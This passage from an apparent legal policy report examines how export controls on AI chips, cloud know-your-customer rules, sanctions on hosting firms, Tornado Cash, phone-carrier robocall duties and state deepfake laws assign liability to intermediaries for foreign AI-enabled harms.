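The reseller could face a civil penalty of $600,000. If it had made the same sale two months earlier, it might have owed nothing, because it generally needed no licence then to sell to a Malaysian buyer unless it knew the server would go on to China.

The domestic sales at the top of the table are a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The original seller may have broken no law, because the export licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers applies only outside the United States. A domestic seller's liability therefore depends on what it knew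 about the customer's plans.

### The May 2025 guidance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists 11 red flags that should make sellers suspicious. They include a large order for delivery to a home address, a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, and a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are headquartered outside China.

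The guidance also recommends checking when a customer was founded and who owns it, and getting a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. A data centre should confirm in writing that the user may operate there, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent audit. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, deserve extra scrutiny.

Some of the flags are too broad to mean much alone. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, which is true of every AI start-up founded since then. A seller can resolve the flag with a few documents, but sellers may still prefer older customers to small foreign start-ups.

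A companion document dealt with cloud companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), three activities may require a licence when they help to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo:

- selling chips to a cloud company that will do the training
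- changing the use of chips that a cloud company already has so that they do it
- providing support or services for it as an American, wherever the training takes place

In each case, the person had to know that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That condition protected most ordinary business. For example, a Malaysian cloud company could train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without a licence. But the condition made the rule hard to apply, because a chip seller in California can rarely know what its customer's customer will do with a model that does not yet exist.

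The bureau added that, even if foreign companies had broken no rule, it might put them on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares this threat to a secondary sanction, which penalises foreigners for dealings outside American jurisdiction.

Another document covered advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, which the bureau believed had probably been made in breach of American rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the document shares the bureau's knowledge with industry. A company that deals in those chips can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The document resembles the bank's letter to Ruth's carrier, except that the bureau in effect wrote to every company at once. Another law firm, Hughes Hubbard, sees the May documents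 as groundwork for more cases based on high probability.

### Cadence, Super Micro and a reseller in California

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes tools for designing chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million for selling about $45 million of its products to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology. The university, which had been on the Entity List, an export blacklist, since 2015, paid nothing. Cadence employees in China knew who the customer was, and one told colleagues to use the front's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

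In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro, and Steven Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwan business, in a case about servers with Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say inspectors saw dummy units because the real servers had gone to China. That December, a recording allegedly captured a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection.

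Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large in Taiwan. On 8 December prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and its customers. Megaspeed is not among the three defendants.

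Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia either. American law often holds a company responsible for what its employees do at work for its benefit, so prosecutors may have been able to charge Super Micro. But if the allegations are true, its inspectors did roughly what the May 2025 guidance recommends, and the smugglers still deceived them. Larger fines might lead the company to inspect more carefully, but they would not make a buyer honest when a senior insider is helping it.

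In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million in servers to China. Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, which American courts cannot punish. The case has not yet gone to trial.

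All of these defendants allegedly knew, or have admitted knowing, what they were doing, so they are more participants in the smuggling than deceived intermediaries. The same is true of most of the 14 people charged in the five cases that EconoTimes reviewed. In the Houston case, prosecutors say Nvidia's labels were replaced at a warehouse with those of a nonexistent company. The cases show that prosecutors can reach the American end of a smuggling network, but they are poor evidence that fear of liability makes an honest seller check its customers more carefully.

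Foreign authorities can sometimes reach people at the overseas end of a chip sale. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a recent chip, had entered China.

### What a cloud company can observe

A company that rents out its chips has a continuing relationship with the user. Egan and Heim based their 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, on this relationship. Cloud companies would run know-your-customer checks, borrowed from banking, on customers that use enough computing to train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a government could limit how much computing a customer gets and stop it at any time.

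*Governing Through the Cloud* developed the idea by giving cloud companies four roles: securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against them. The table shows what the companies can use to carry out these roles.

| What the company can observe | What it can infer | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names, registration documents and stated owners | Whether the customer is on a blacklist or part of a Chinese group | Who controls a shell company |
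| Cards and bank accounts | Where payments come from, and whether several accounts share a payer | Who funds the payer |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Whether the work succeeded |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Whether the customer is probably training a model or serving users | The data, the code and the purpose |

A cloud company can use chip-hours to estimate how much computation a customer could have done. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. A customer that rents 1,000 of them for 60 days can therefore do at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and at typical efficiency about 2 × 10²⁴. Network traffic helps the company tell whether the customer was training a model or serving users. Training a large model usually keeps many chips exchanging data steadily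 for weeks, while serving users produces external traffic that rises and falls during the day.

None of this distinguishes a model for weapons research from one for weather forecasts. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. A government that collected their reports could add up the figures, but only if the companies could tell that the accounts belonged to the same customer.

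*From Compute to Coercion* recommends scaling a cloud company's duties to the severity and likelihood of harm and to the company's knowledge, control and leverage. For an ordinary small customer, the company might have to check the customer's identity and keep basic records. A company that rents out thousands of chips might also have to report high-risk work and suspend the customer responsible. This seems sensible, though companies would need to know in advance which duties applied to them.

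### From identity checks to the November 2026 rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for a much larger group than Egan and Heim had in mind. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and find out who ultimately owned it. They would also have had to report customers that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted accounts held by particular people or from particular countries.

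The identity checks rested on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. The identity checks still had a legal basis after the revocation.

This proposal would have suited Ruth's case better than any chip control because it had no minimum size, and the Larkvoice group needed only a few processors. But a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking the ones who say they are American, so nearly everyone would have had to produce documents. Both the group and honest customers who disliked this could have moved to a foreign cloud company.

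Members of Congress have concentrated on chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for using a controlled chip remotely, as it does for exporting one. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are and make sellers report diversion.

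Chinese companies rented access abroad to chips they could not import. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that they trained their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any foreign country. But it stated that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

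The Bureau of Industry and Security went further on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. This requirement no longer depends on the model's purpose, except that systems for recommending products or posts are exempt. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

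Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which draw about a megawatt, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together toward it.

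The operator also needs a licence if it starts such a service after the chips arrive. An operator that already provided the service has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Many of these operators have no property in the United States for a court to seize, but they will want the next generation of chips, so the bureau can put pressure on them in a way that Ruth could not.

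The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American-headquartered group and the seller meets reporting requirements. Officials therefore don't have to prove that a seller knew what would happen to the chips after the sale. The rule also burdens honest Malaysian buyers because some others in the region smuggle chips.

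### How good a control point is computing power?

Advanced chips are easier to control than most things that help people misuse AI. Few companies can make them, large training runs need thousands of them, and nobody can copy a chip the way the Larkvoice group copied the speech model. Kraakman's condition is that a third party be able to prevent the misconduct reliably. Chip sellers meet it fairly well, provided the misconduct needs a lot of chips.

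Smuggling weakens this advantage, and checking the location of chips could restore some of it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore contacts a chip and gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The method also requires the chip to have a secret key that nobody can copy to another device. But smugglers could no longer fool an inspector by using a hair dryer to swap stickers. A location check would not detect a customer in Shenzhen who uses, legally or illegally, a chip that never leaves Singapore.

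Shell companies are a harder problem, since the rules on both sales and rentals depend on knowing who owns the customer. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, but six weeks later it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). For AI chips, the rule on Chinese headquarters covers many of the same subsidiaries. Neither rule helps if a Singaporean with no visible link to China owns the company on paper. EconoTimes describes a Tampa case in which the buyer of the chips was supposedly an estate agency, but prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal. A seller could have discovered this, but a careful smuggler would use a data-centre company, which would be a more plausible buyer.

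The Bureau of Industry and Security can influence foreign cloud companies only while they need American technology. Those that run on Chinese chips have less to lose, though they could still be put on the Entity List. American policy has also been inconsistent about how much to withhold. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened the way to case-by-case approval of exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China itself. It requires the Chinese buyer to run strict know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This makes a company outside the reach of American courts responsible for policing others who are also outside it. The bureau can refuse the next licence if the checks fail, but it first has to discover the failure.

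More efficient training may weaken the argument most in the long run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. With 760 H100s, roughly the new limit, a company could repeat that run in five months. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result sixfold each year, the run would take 25 days after one year and about four days after two. The bureau would have to keep lowering the limit to control the same capability, and each reduction would cover more ordinary customers.

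The controls could still slow a rival at the frontier, because companies with more chips can use the better methods too. That is a good reason to regulate computing when the concern is which country has the most capable military AI, but not when it is voice cloning or fake nudes, which already take so little computing that no sensible limit would catch them. For those, the most a cloud company can usefully do is check its customers' identities so that they can be named.

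### China's draft controls on AI technologies

China is considering export controls on AI technology itself. An October 2026 draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through interfaces such as a chatbot's website.

By contrast, the United States' November rule also formally removed a licence requirement for some model weights. The Biden administration had introduced the requirement in January 2025, but nobody had ever enforced it. American regulators now treat renting out many chips much like exporting them, while the Chinese draft distinguishes sharply between access to a model and its export.

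The Chinese distinction has a sound basis, since a developer can cut off a customer who uses its servers but can't recall a copy of its model. The distinction would also affect whom victims can sue. If a Chinese developer needs a licence to let a Frankfurt company run its model, but none to serve German customers from Hangzhou, it has a reason to serve them from Hangzhou. The developer would then have better records of what its users do, but a German victim might have no local company to sue and no easy way to obtain those records.

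## Hosts, banks and software authors under sanctions

Export controls mostly restrict what a company may sell, while sanctions restrict whom it may deal with. A government that can't arrest someone can, without a trial, put the person's name on a public list, freeze any of their property within its reach, and forbid its own citizens and companies to do business with them. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the main American list.

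Suppose OFAC identifies the Larkvoice group and lists it on 1 March. From that day, the cloud company may not rent it processors and the app store may not pay it. Both must freeze any of the group's money they hold and report it. Ruth gets none of this money, because a freeze does not transfer it to victims, and any penalties go to the government. A listing also requires a name, and although OFAC can list an alias or a cryptocurrency account, the group could replace either in minutes. Sanctions therefore work much better against a known wrongdoer abroad than against an anonymous one.

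### Liability without knowledge

U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* warns that OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis. The cloud company would therefore break the law by renting to the group after 1 March, even if it had checked the account properly and still believed the false name. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

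The maximum civil penalty is about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. OFAC's guidelines set a much lower starting point for honest mistakes. The table shows the starting point for a single $2,000 rental payment, before OFAC adjusts it for factors such as the quality of the company's compliance programme.

| | Company reports the violation itself | OFAC finds it another way |
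|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Egregious case | About $189,000 | About $378,000 |

Under a knowledge test, the phone carrier was better off if its engineer never looked. Under sanctions rules, a company that finds and reports its own mistake starts with a much smaller penalty. It still has some reason not to look, since an undiscovered violation brings no penalty.

The freeze extends to any company in which listed persons together own at least half, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. OFAC has listed three men who each own 33% of Aeza, a Russian hosting firm. If one of them bought a third of a new company in Dubai and unlisted people owned the rest, Americans could still deal with it, but not if two of them each bought a third. The American rule counts only ownership, so a listed person can evade it by having a friend own the company on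 paper, as with chip exports. The EU and Britain also consider control.

### How sanctions reach foreign companies

International dollar payments usually pass through a bank in the United States. A foreign bank that sends one for a customer on a US sanctions list can be punished for causing the American bank to break the rules. BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, mainly for moving money through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

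Secondary sanctions don't require any such link to the United States. They let OFAC list a foreign company for dealing with someone already on the list, or cut a foreign bank off from its accounts at American banks. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* attaches the warning "secondary sanctions risk" to the entries for Aeza's officers. Secondary sanctions generally apply only to significant transactions that the foreign company knew about, so they are narrower than an American company's civil liability.

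The threat is still powerful, and it works even if no American court has jurisdiction over the intermediary. Suppose a bank in Dubai earns $50,000 a year from a Russian hosting firm and $40 million from business that requires dollars. If keeping the firm creates more than a one in 800 chance of losing a year's dollar business, the bank is better off dropping the firm.

### Zservers, Aeza and Funnull

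In 2025 several governments sanctioned companies that sell "bulletproof" hosting, meaning servers for customers who want a host that ignores complaints and police requests. The UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network* argues that acting against one such host can disrupt hundreds or thousands of criminals at once. The outcomes for three of the sanctioned companies give that argument only limited support.

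Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, on 11 February 2025. Its customers included affiliates of LockBit, a gang that locks victims' computer files and demands a ransom. The Record reports that American officials cited a 2023 attack on the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The day after the sanctions, Dutch police seized 127 of the servers Zservers used in Amsterdam, which took them offline, something sanctions alone could not do. Warminsky reports in *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* that the police had been investigating the company for a year and announced no arrests.

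Aeza had no such weak point. It had rented servers to a drug market, a ransomware group and operators of password-stealing programs. The United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. The security firm Silent Push observed that by 20 July some of Aeza's internet addresses were moving to a network run by Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The new network was ten days old and already had more than 2,100 addresses. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that the American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore that November, about four months after the move began, along with front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

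Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, most resembles the Larkvoice group's suppliers. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* reports that Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to people running fake investment websites. It also supplied web designs and generated many site names, so that scammers could move quickly when a host took a site down. American victims reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

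OFAC listed Funnull in May 2025 for giving material or technological support to cybercrime. The legal basis the Treasury quoted does not mention knowledge or intent. Read literally, it might also cover the cloud companies that sold Funnull the IP addresses, though the Treasury did not list them. That restraint makes sense, because officials can warn or regulate a major cloud company without cutting it off from the economy, but it leaves much to their judgment.

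A year after the listing, the scam network that relied on Funnull was still operating, using front companies and large, legitimate cloud providers, according to Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026). Silent Push found that the network had begun blocking visitors from the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions* reports that it had also expanded into Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. The listing may therefore have protected some Americans while moving the harm to people elsewhere.

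American companies were slow to act too, even under strict liability. In July 2025 KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Funnull's administrator, Liu Lizhi, whom OFAC had listed by name, still had accounts at Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and X. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* lists Hugging Face among the companies that might need to act.

### A Dutch host under arrest

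Sanctions have more force when authorities can reach a supplier to the listed person. In May 2025 the EU listed PQHosting and the two Moldovan brothers behind it for aiding Russian operations against Europe. News of the listing had leaked nearly two weeks earlier, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the network passed to WorkTitans, a Dutch company, in that time. On 18 May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested the two men who controlled WorkTitans, accusing them of making resources available to listed parties.

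One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and says the transfer happened before they took effect. He also objects that closing a hosting company "will harm many people who have done nothing wrong". He has a point, whatever a court decides about him, because the company told customers after the raid that the data on their servers was lost. A seizure like this takes honest customers offline too, whereas a court can order a host to cut off a single customer.

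### Sanctions cases that involve AI

A few sanctions cases have involved AI, but none concerned an AI product supplied to criminals. On December 31, 2024, OFAC sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow group that it accused of using generative AI to produce disinformation about the American election. The Treasury said Russian military intelligence had helped pay for a server to run the AI tools so that foreign hosts could not block them. A group that runs a model on its own server relies on fewer suppliers that sanctions can deter.

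In October 2026 the United States blocked the property of Chinese investment funds linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted him in January of stealing the company's AI secrets, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could impose sanctions over the "theft" of American models. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) describes this as a threat against the Chinese developers. Both the blocking and the threat concern how someone obtained AI technology, not what users did with it.

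OFAC has also listed developers of ordinary software. Mr. Sanctions' *September 9, 2026* (2026) describes Anwen, a Cambodian app developer that built a payment wallet for Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace that the Treasury links to scams. Anwen is a fairly easy case because it built the wallet for a particular criminal business. Most open-weight developers instead publish for anyone to use, as the programmers of Tornado Cash did.

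### Tornado Cash

Transfers of the cryptocurrency ether are public, so anyone can follow money from one account to the next. Tornado Cash, which three developers launched in 2019, hides which account the money came from. Users deposit equal amounts into a shared pool. Each can later withdraw to a new account by supplying a mathematical proof that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. If 500 people have deposited one ether each, a withdrawal could have come from any of them. The pools are programs stored on the Ethereum network, and in 2020 the developers gave up the power to change or delete them.

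OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The listing made it illegal for Americans to use its pools, even for lawful reasons such as keeping a donation private. GitHub, where programmers share code, removed the project's files and suspended some developers' accounts. Pranksters sent small sums through the pools to celebrities, who could not refuse them and had technically received forbidden property. OFAC then said it would not prioritize enforcement over these unwanted gifts. It also said Americans could still copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored the files.

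Six Tornado Cash users sued over its sanctions listing, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. They accepted that North Korea could keep using the programs, but said that updating the law was a job for Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, and a month later a district judge declared the original listing unlawful.

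In the criminal case, prosecutors charged two of the developers in 2023: Roman Semenov, who remained out of reach, and Roman Storm, who lived in Washington State. They argued that Storm ran a business around the code, including the website most people used, and knew criminals were using it. The developers had added a filter to the website that blocked listed accounts, but a thief could get around it by first moving the money to another account.

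In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors sought a second trial on the unresolved charges. Two weeks after the verdict, a Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that where software is truly decentralised and its makers never control users' money, prosecutors would not bring new charges like the one on which Storm was convicted.

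A Dutch court treated the third developer, Alexey Pertsev, more harshly, sentencing him in 2024 to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The court reasoned that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it and that they had chosen not to build in effective safeguards. Pertsev appealed.

Judges find a mixer easier to deal with when one person operates it. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction. Much of the appeal concerned whether the evidence reliably linked him to the mixer.

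### What carries over to open-weight models

The table compares Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools with the open-weight speech model in the Larkvoice case.

| | Tornado Cash pools | Speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the author withdraw it? | No | Only the author's own upload, not other people's copies |
| Can the author forbid anyone to use it? | No | Yes, through a licence, though criminals will ignore it |
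| Does it handle money? | Yes | No |
| What keeps it running? | Thousands of computers on the Ethereum network | Any suitable computer with a copy |

If OFAC listed the model's foreign developer, Americans would have to stop paying it, and Hugging Face would probably have to close its account. It is less clear whether a hospital in Ohio could keep using a copy it downloaded last year to help patients who are losing their voices. The hospital could cite the appeals ruling, because the developer can no longer control that copy. But the developer may still hold copyright in the model, and a licence that forbids certain uses is an attempt to exclude people. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The hospital could also argue that the statute protects trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, but courts have not settled whether that includes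 model weights.

Storm's conviction applies less well to AI developers, because it rests on a law that requires a licence to move other people's money, and no comparable American law requires one to publish a model. The prosecutors' emphasis on the website is more relevant. A developer that only publishes weights resembles the pools' author, but one that also sells access to the model on its own servers looks more like the website's operator, and it can block users on the sanctions list.

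Sanctions on hosts may work better against large models than sanctions did against Tornado Cash. Use of Tornado Cash's pools fell after the listing but never stopped, because the Ethereum network kept running them. A model with a trillion parameters needs expensive servers, which a listed group usually has to rent. Sanctions on hosts would probably do less against the speech model, which can run on a good home computer.

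### Banks that drop lawful customers

A bank can also protect itself by refusing a whole category of customers. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from each of 1,000 small charities that work in war zones, and one of them will unknowingly pay a listed person. The charities bring in $300,000 a year, and the maximum penalty is about $378,000. If the bank expects to pay the maximum, it will close all 1,000 accounts to avoid that one payment. It ignores the other 999 charities' losses, as Hamdani's objection to intermediary liability predicts. An honest mistake would usually cost far less under OFAC's guidelines, but an investigation is itself expensive, and bankers remember the penalty BNP Paribas paid for violating sanctions.

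Surveys suggest that such withdrawal is common. In 2015 the World Bank found that three quarters of the large international banks it surveyed had cut back the accounts they provide to foreign banks for cross-border payments. The Bank for International Settlements counted about 20% fewer banks providing these accounts in 2018 than in 2011, although the value of payments had grown. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, and 37% reported delayed transfers.

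These figures don't isolate the effect of sanctions, because banks also worry about money-laundering rules and some of these customers were never profitable. The Treasury's 2023 review of the problem identified profitability as the main factor. But profitability depends partly on sanctions, because checking a customer for links to listed persons is one of the costs that make a small account unprofitable.

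OFAC usually responds with a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use without applying. When the United States blocked the funds linked to Ding, OFAC issued a general licence with *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). In September 2022 it widened a licence for internet services, including some cloud services, to help Iranians communicate, and that December it added licences for humanitarian work across many sanctions programmes. It also answers common questions publicly, as it did about Tornado Cash.

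Licences to serve people in sanctioned countries can come late. GitHub restricted developers in Iran in 2019 and did not get a specific licence to restore full service until January 2021. A general licence also leaves each company free to refuse. Before processing a charity's payment to Syria, a bank still has to pay someone to confirm that a licence covers it, and if the charity brings in only $300 a year, that may not cover an hour of a lawyer's time.

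## Domestic carriers and sharers of foreign AI content

A scammer abroad, sanctioned or not, usually depends on companies and individuals that American courts can reach to get a call or video to people in the United States. Phone carriers are the easier case for liability because they charge for carrying calls and keep records of them. Someone who reposts a fake video is usually unpaid, may well believe it is real, and has a constitutional right to speak.

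### Gateway carriers

In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, imposed new duties on gateway providers. According to Perkins Coie's *FCC Requires Gateway Providers to Combat Foreign-Based Robocalls*, these are American companies that receive calls directly from a foreign phone company and pass them on. The FCC chose them because their networks are the main entry point for robocalls (automated calls) from abroad.

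Suppose the Larkvoice group had used a phone company in its own country. That company hands the call for Ruth to a gateway in Miami, which passes it to a wholesale carrier, which passes it to Ruth's phone company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Robocall Obligations on Gateway Providers* (2022) and *FCC Shifts Regulatory Landscape for Gateway Providers* list what the gateway has to do:

- attach a digital signature to calls that arrive over the internet without one
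- take reasonable steps to know the foreign company that sends it calls
- answer tracing requests within 24 hours
- block illegal calls when the FCC tells it to, along with calls that display certain numbers nobody should be calling from, such as a tax office line that only receives calls

For a foreign call, the signature usually confirms only where the call entered the American network, not who made it. It makes the call easier to trace, but it would not show Ruth that her grandson's voice was synthetic.

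The Industry Traceback Group, which phone companies run, traces a call backwards from the person who received it. It gives Ruth's phone company the time of the call and the two numbers, and the company looks up which carrier handed it the call. The Traceback Group then asks that carrier where it got the call. If all three American companies take the full 24 hours, the trace reaches the foreign phone company in three days. That company may refuse to answer or may name a customer who doesn't exist, but the FCC still knows which gateway let the calls in and can order it to block them. Three days is fast enough to help because the Larkvoice group needs eight weeks, whereas pursuing the wrongdoer first, as Germany requires, would take too long.

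A gateway that breaks the rules can lose its place in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies file their plans for stopping illegal calls. Other carriers must then refuse its traffic, "essentially ending its ability to operate", as Telecompetitor puts it. The FCC can therefore punish a company that can't pay a fine. The threat also works abroad, because American carriers must block calls displaying American numbers from any foreign company not in the database. Officials have the same kind of leverage over foreign buyers of advanced chips.

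The carrier in the original Larkvoice case sold numbers directly to the group, so it was probably the originating carrier rather than a gateway. That distinction matters less since a 2023 order in the Federal Register extended to all voice providers the duties on tracing, blocking and knowing the previous company in the chain. None of these rules requires a carrier to repay Ruth.

It is hard to say how well these rules work. Nextgov's *FCC Rule for Blocking Overseas Robocalls Receives Approval* (2022) cites the FCC's description of gateways as a "critical choke-point" and a finding that 65% of the providers caught transmitting illegal robocalls were foreign companies or gateways. This figure, from 2021, counts companies rather than calls, and it helps justify targeting gateways but does not measure results. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database, but mainly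 because they had not corrected defective filings. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2022 and 53 billion in 2024. Those totals include pharmacy reminders and other lawful calls, so illegal foreign calls could have fallen without changing them much. But there is no sign of a dramatic improvement, and the owner of a barred company can try again under a new name.

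### The cloned Biden call

The best-known American case of a cloned voice had a domestic culprit. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted he was behind it. According to Perkins Coie, he wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, chose the number recipients would see, and had another company send the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom. The FCC decided that he had initiated the calls even though others placed them, and fined him $6 million.

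Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The FCC accused Lingo of giving the calls the highest grade of signature, which vouched for a number Lingo had not properly checked. It did not accuse Lingo of knowing that the voice was fake. The penalty was therefore for Lingo's own failure, which is easier to justify than a penalty for Kramer's lie.

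In June 2025 a state jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in that primary, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. Voters had also brought a civil suit. The League of Women Voters reports that Lingo and two other companies settled, and that a court order against Kramer then ended the case.

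Finding Kramer gave officials someone to pursue, but it did not spare the carrier or guarantee that he would pay. The government can sue him for the $6 million, and the jury based its verdict on what he had done rather than on whether a court could reach him.

### Laws against sharing election deepfakes

State legislators have tried to reach people who spread election fakes as well as those who make them. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reports that 31 states had such laws by June 2026. Twenty-eight of them require a disclosure that the content is fake, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some fakes even with a disclosure. The table shows four laws that have led to court cases. All four apply whether or not anyone can find the maker.

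| Law | Whom it covers | Knowledge required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | A user's report, followed by 72 hours to remove the fake | Struck down in August 2025 under Section 230 |
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes a fake, with lighter rules for broadcasters and websites | Knowledge that it is false, or reckless disregard of the truth | Struck down in August 2025 on free-speech grounds |
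| Hawaii Act 191 | Anyone who distributes a fake, with exemptions for most platforms and broadcasters | Recklessness | Struck down in January 2026 on free-speech grounds |
| Minnesota's 2023 ban | Anyone who disseminates a fake near an election | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result | In force, with a challenge pending |

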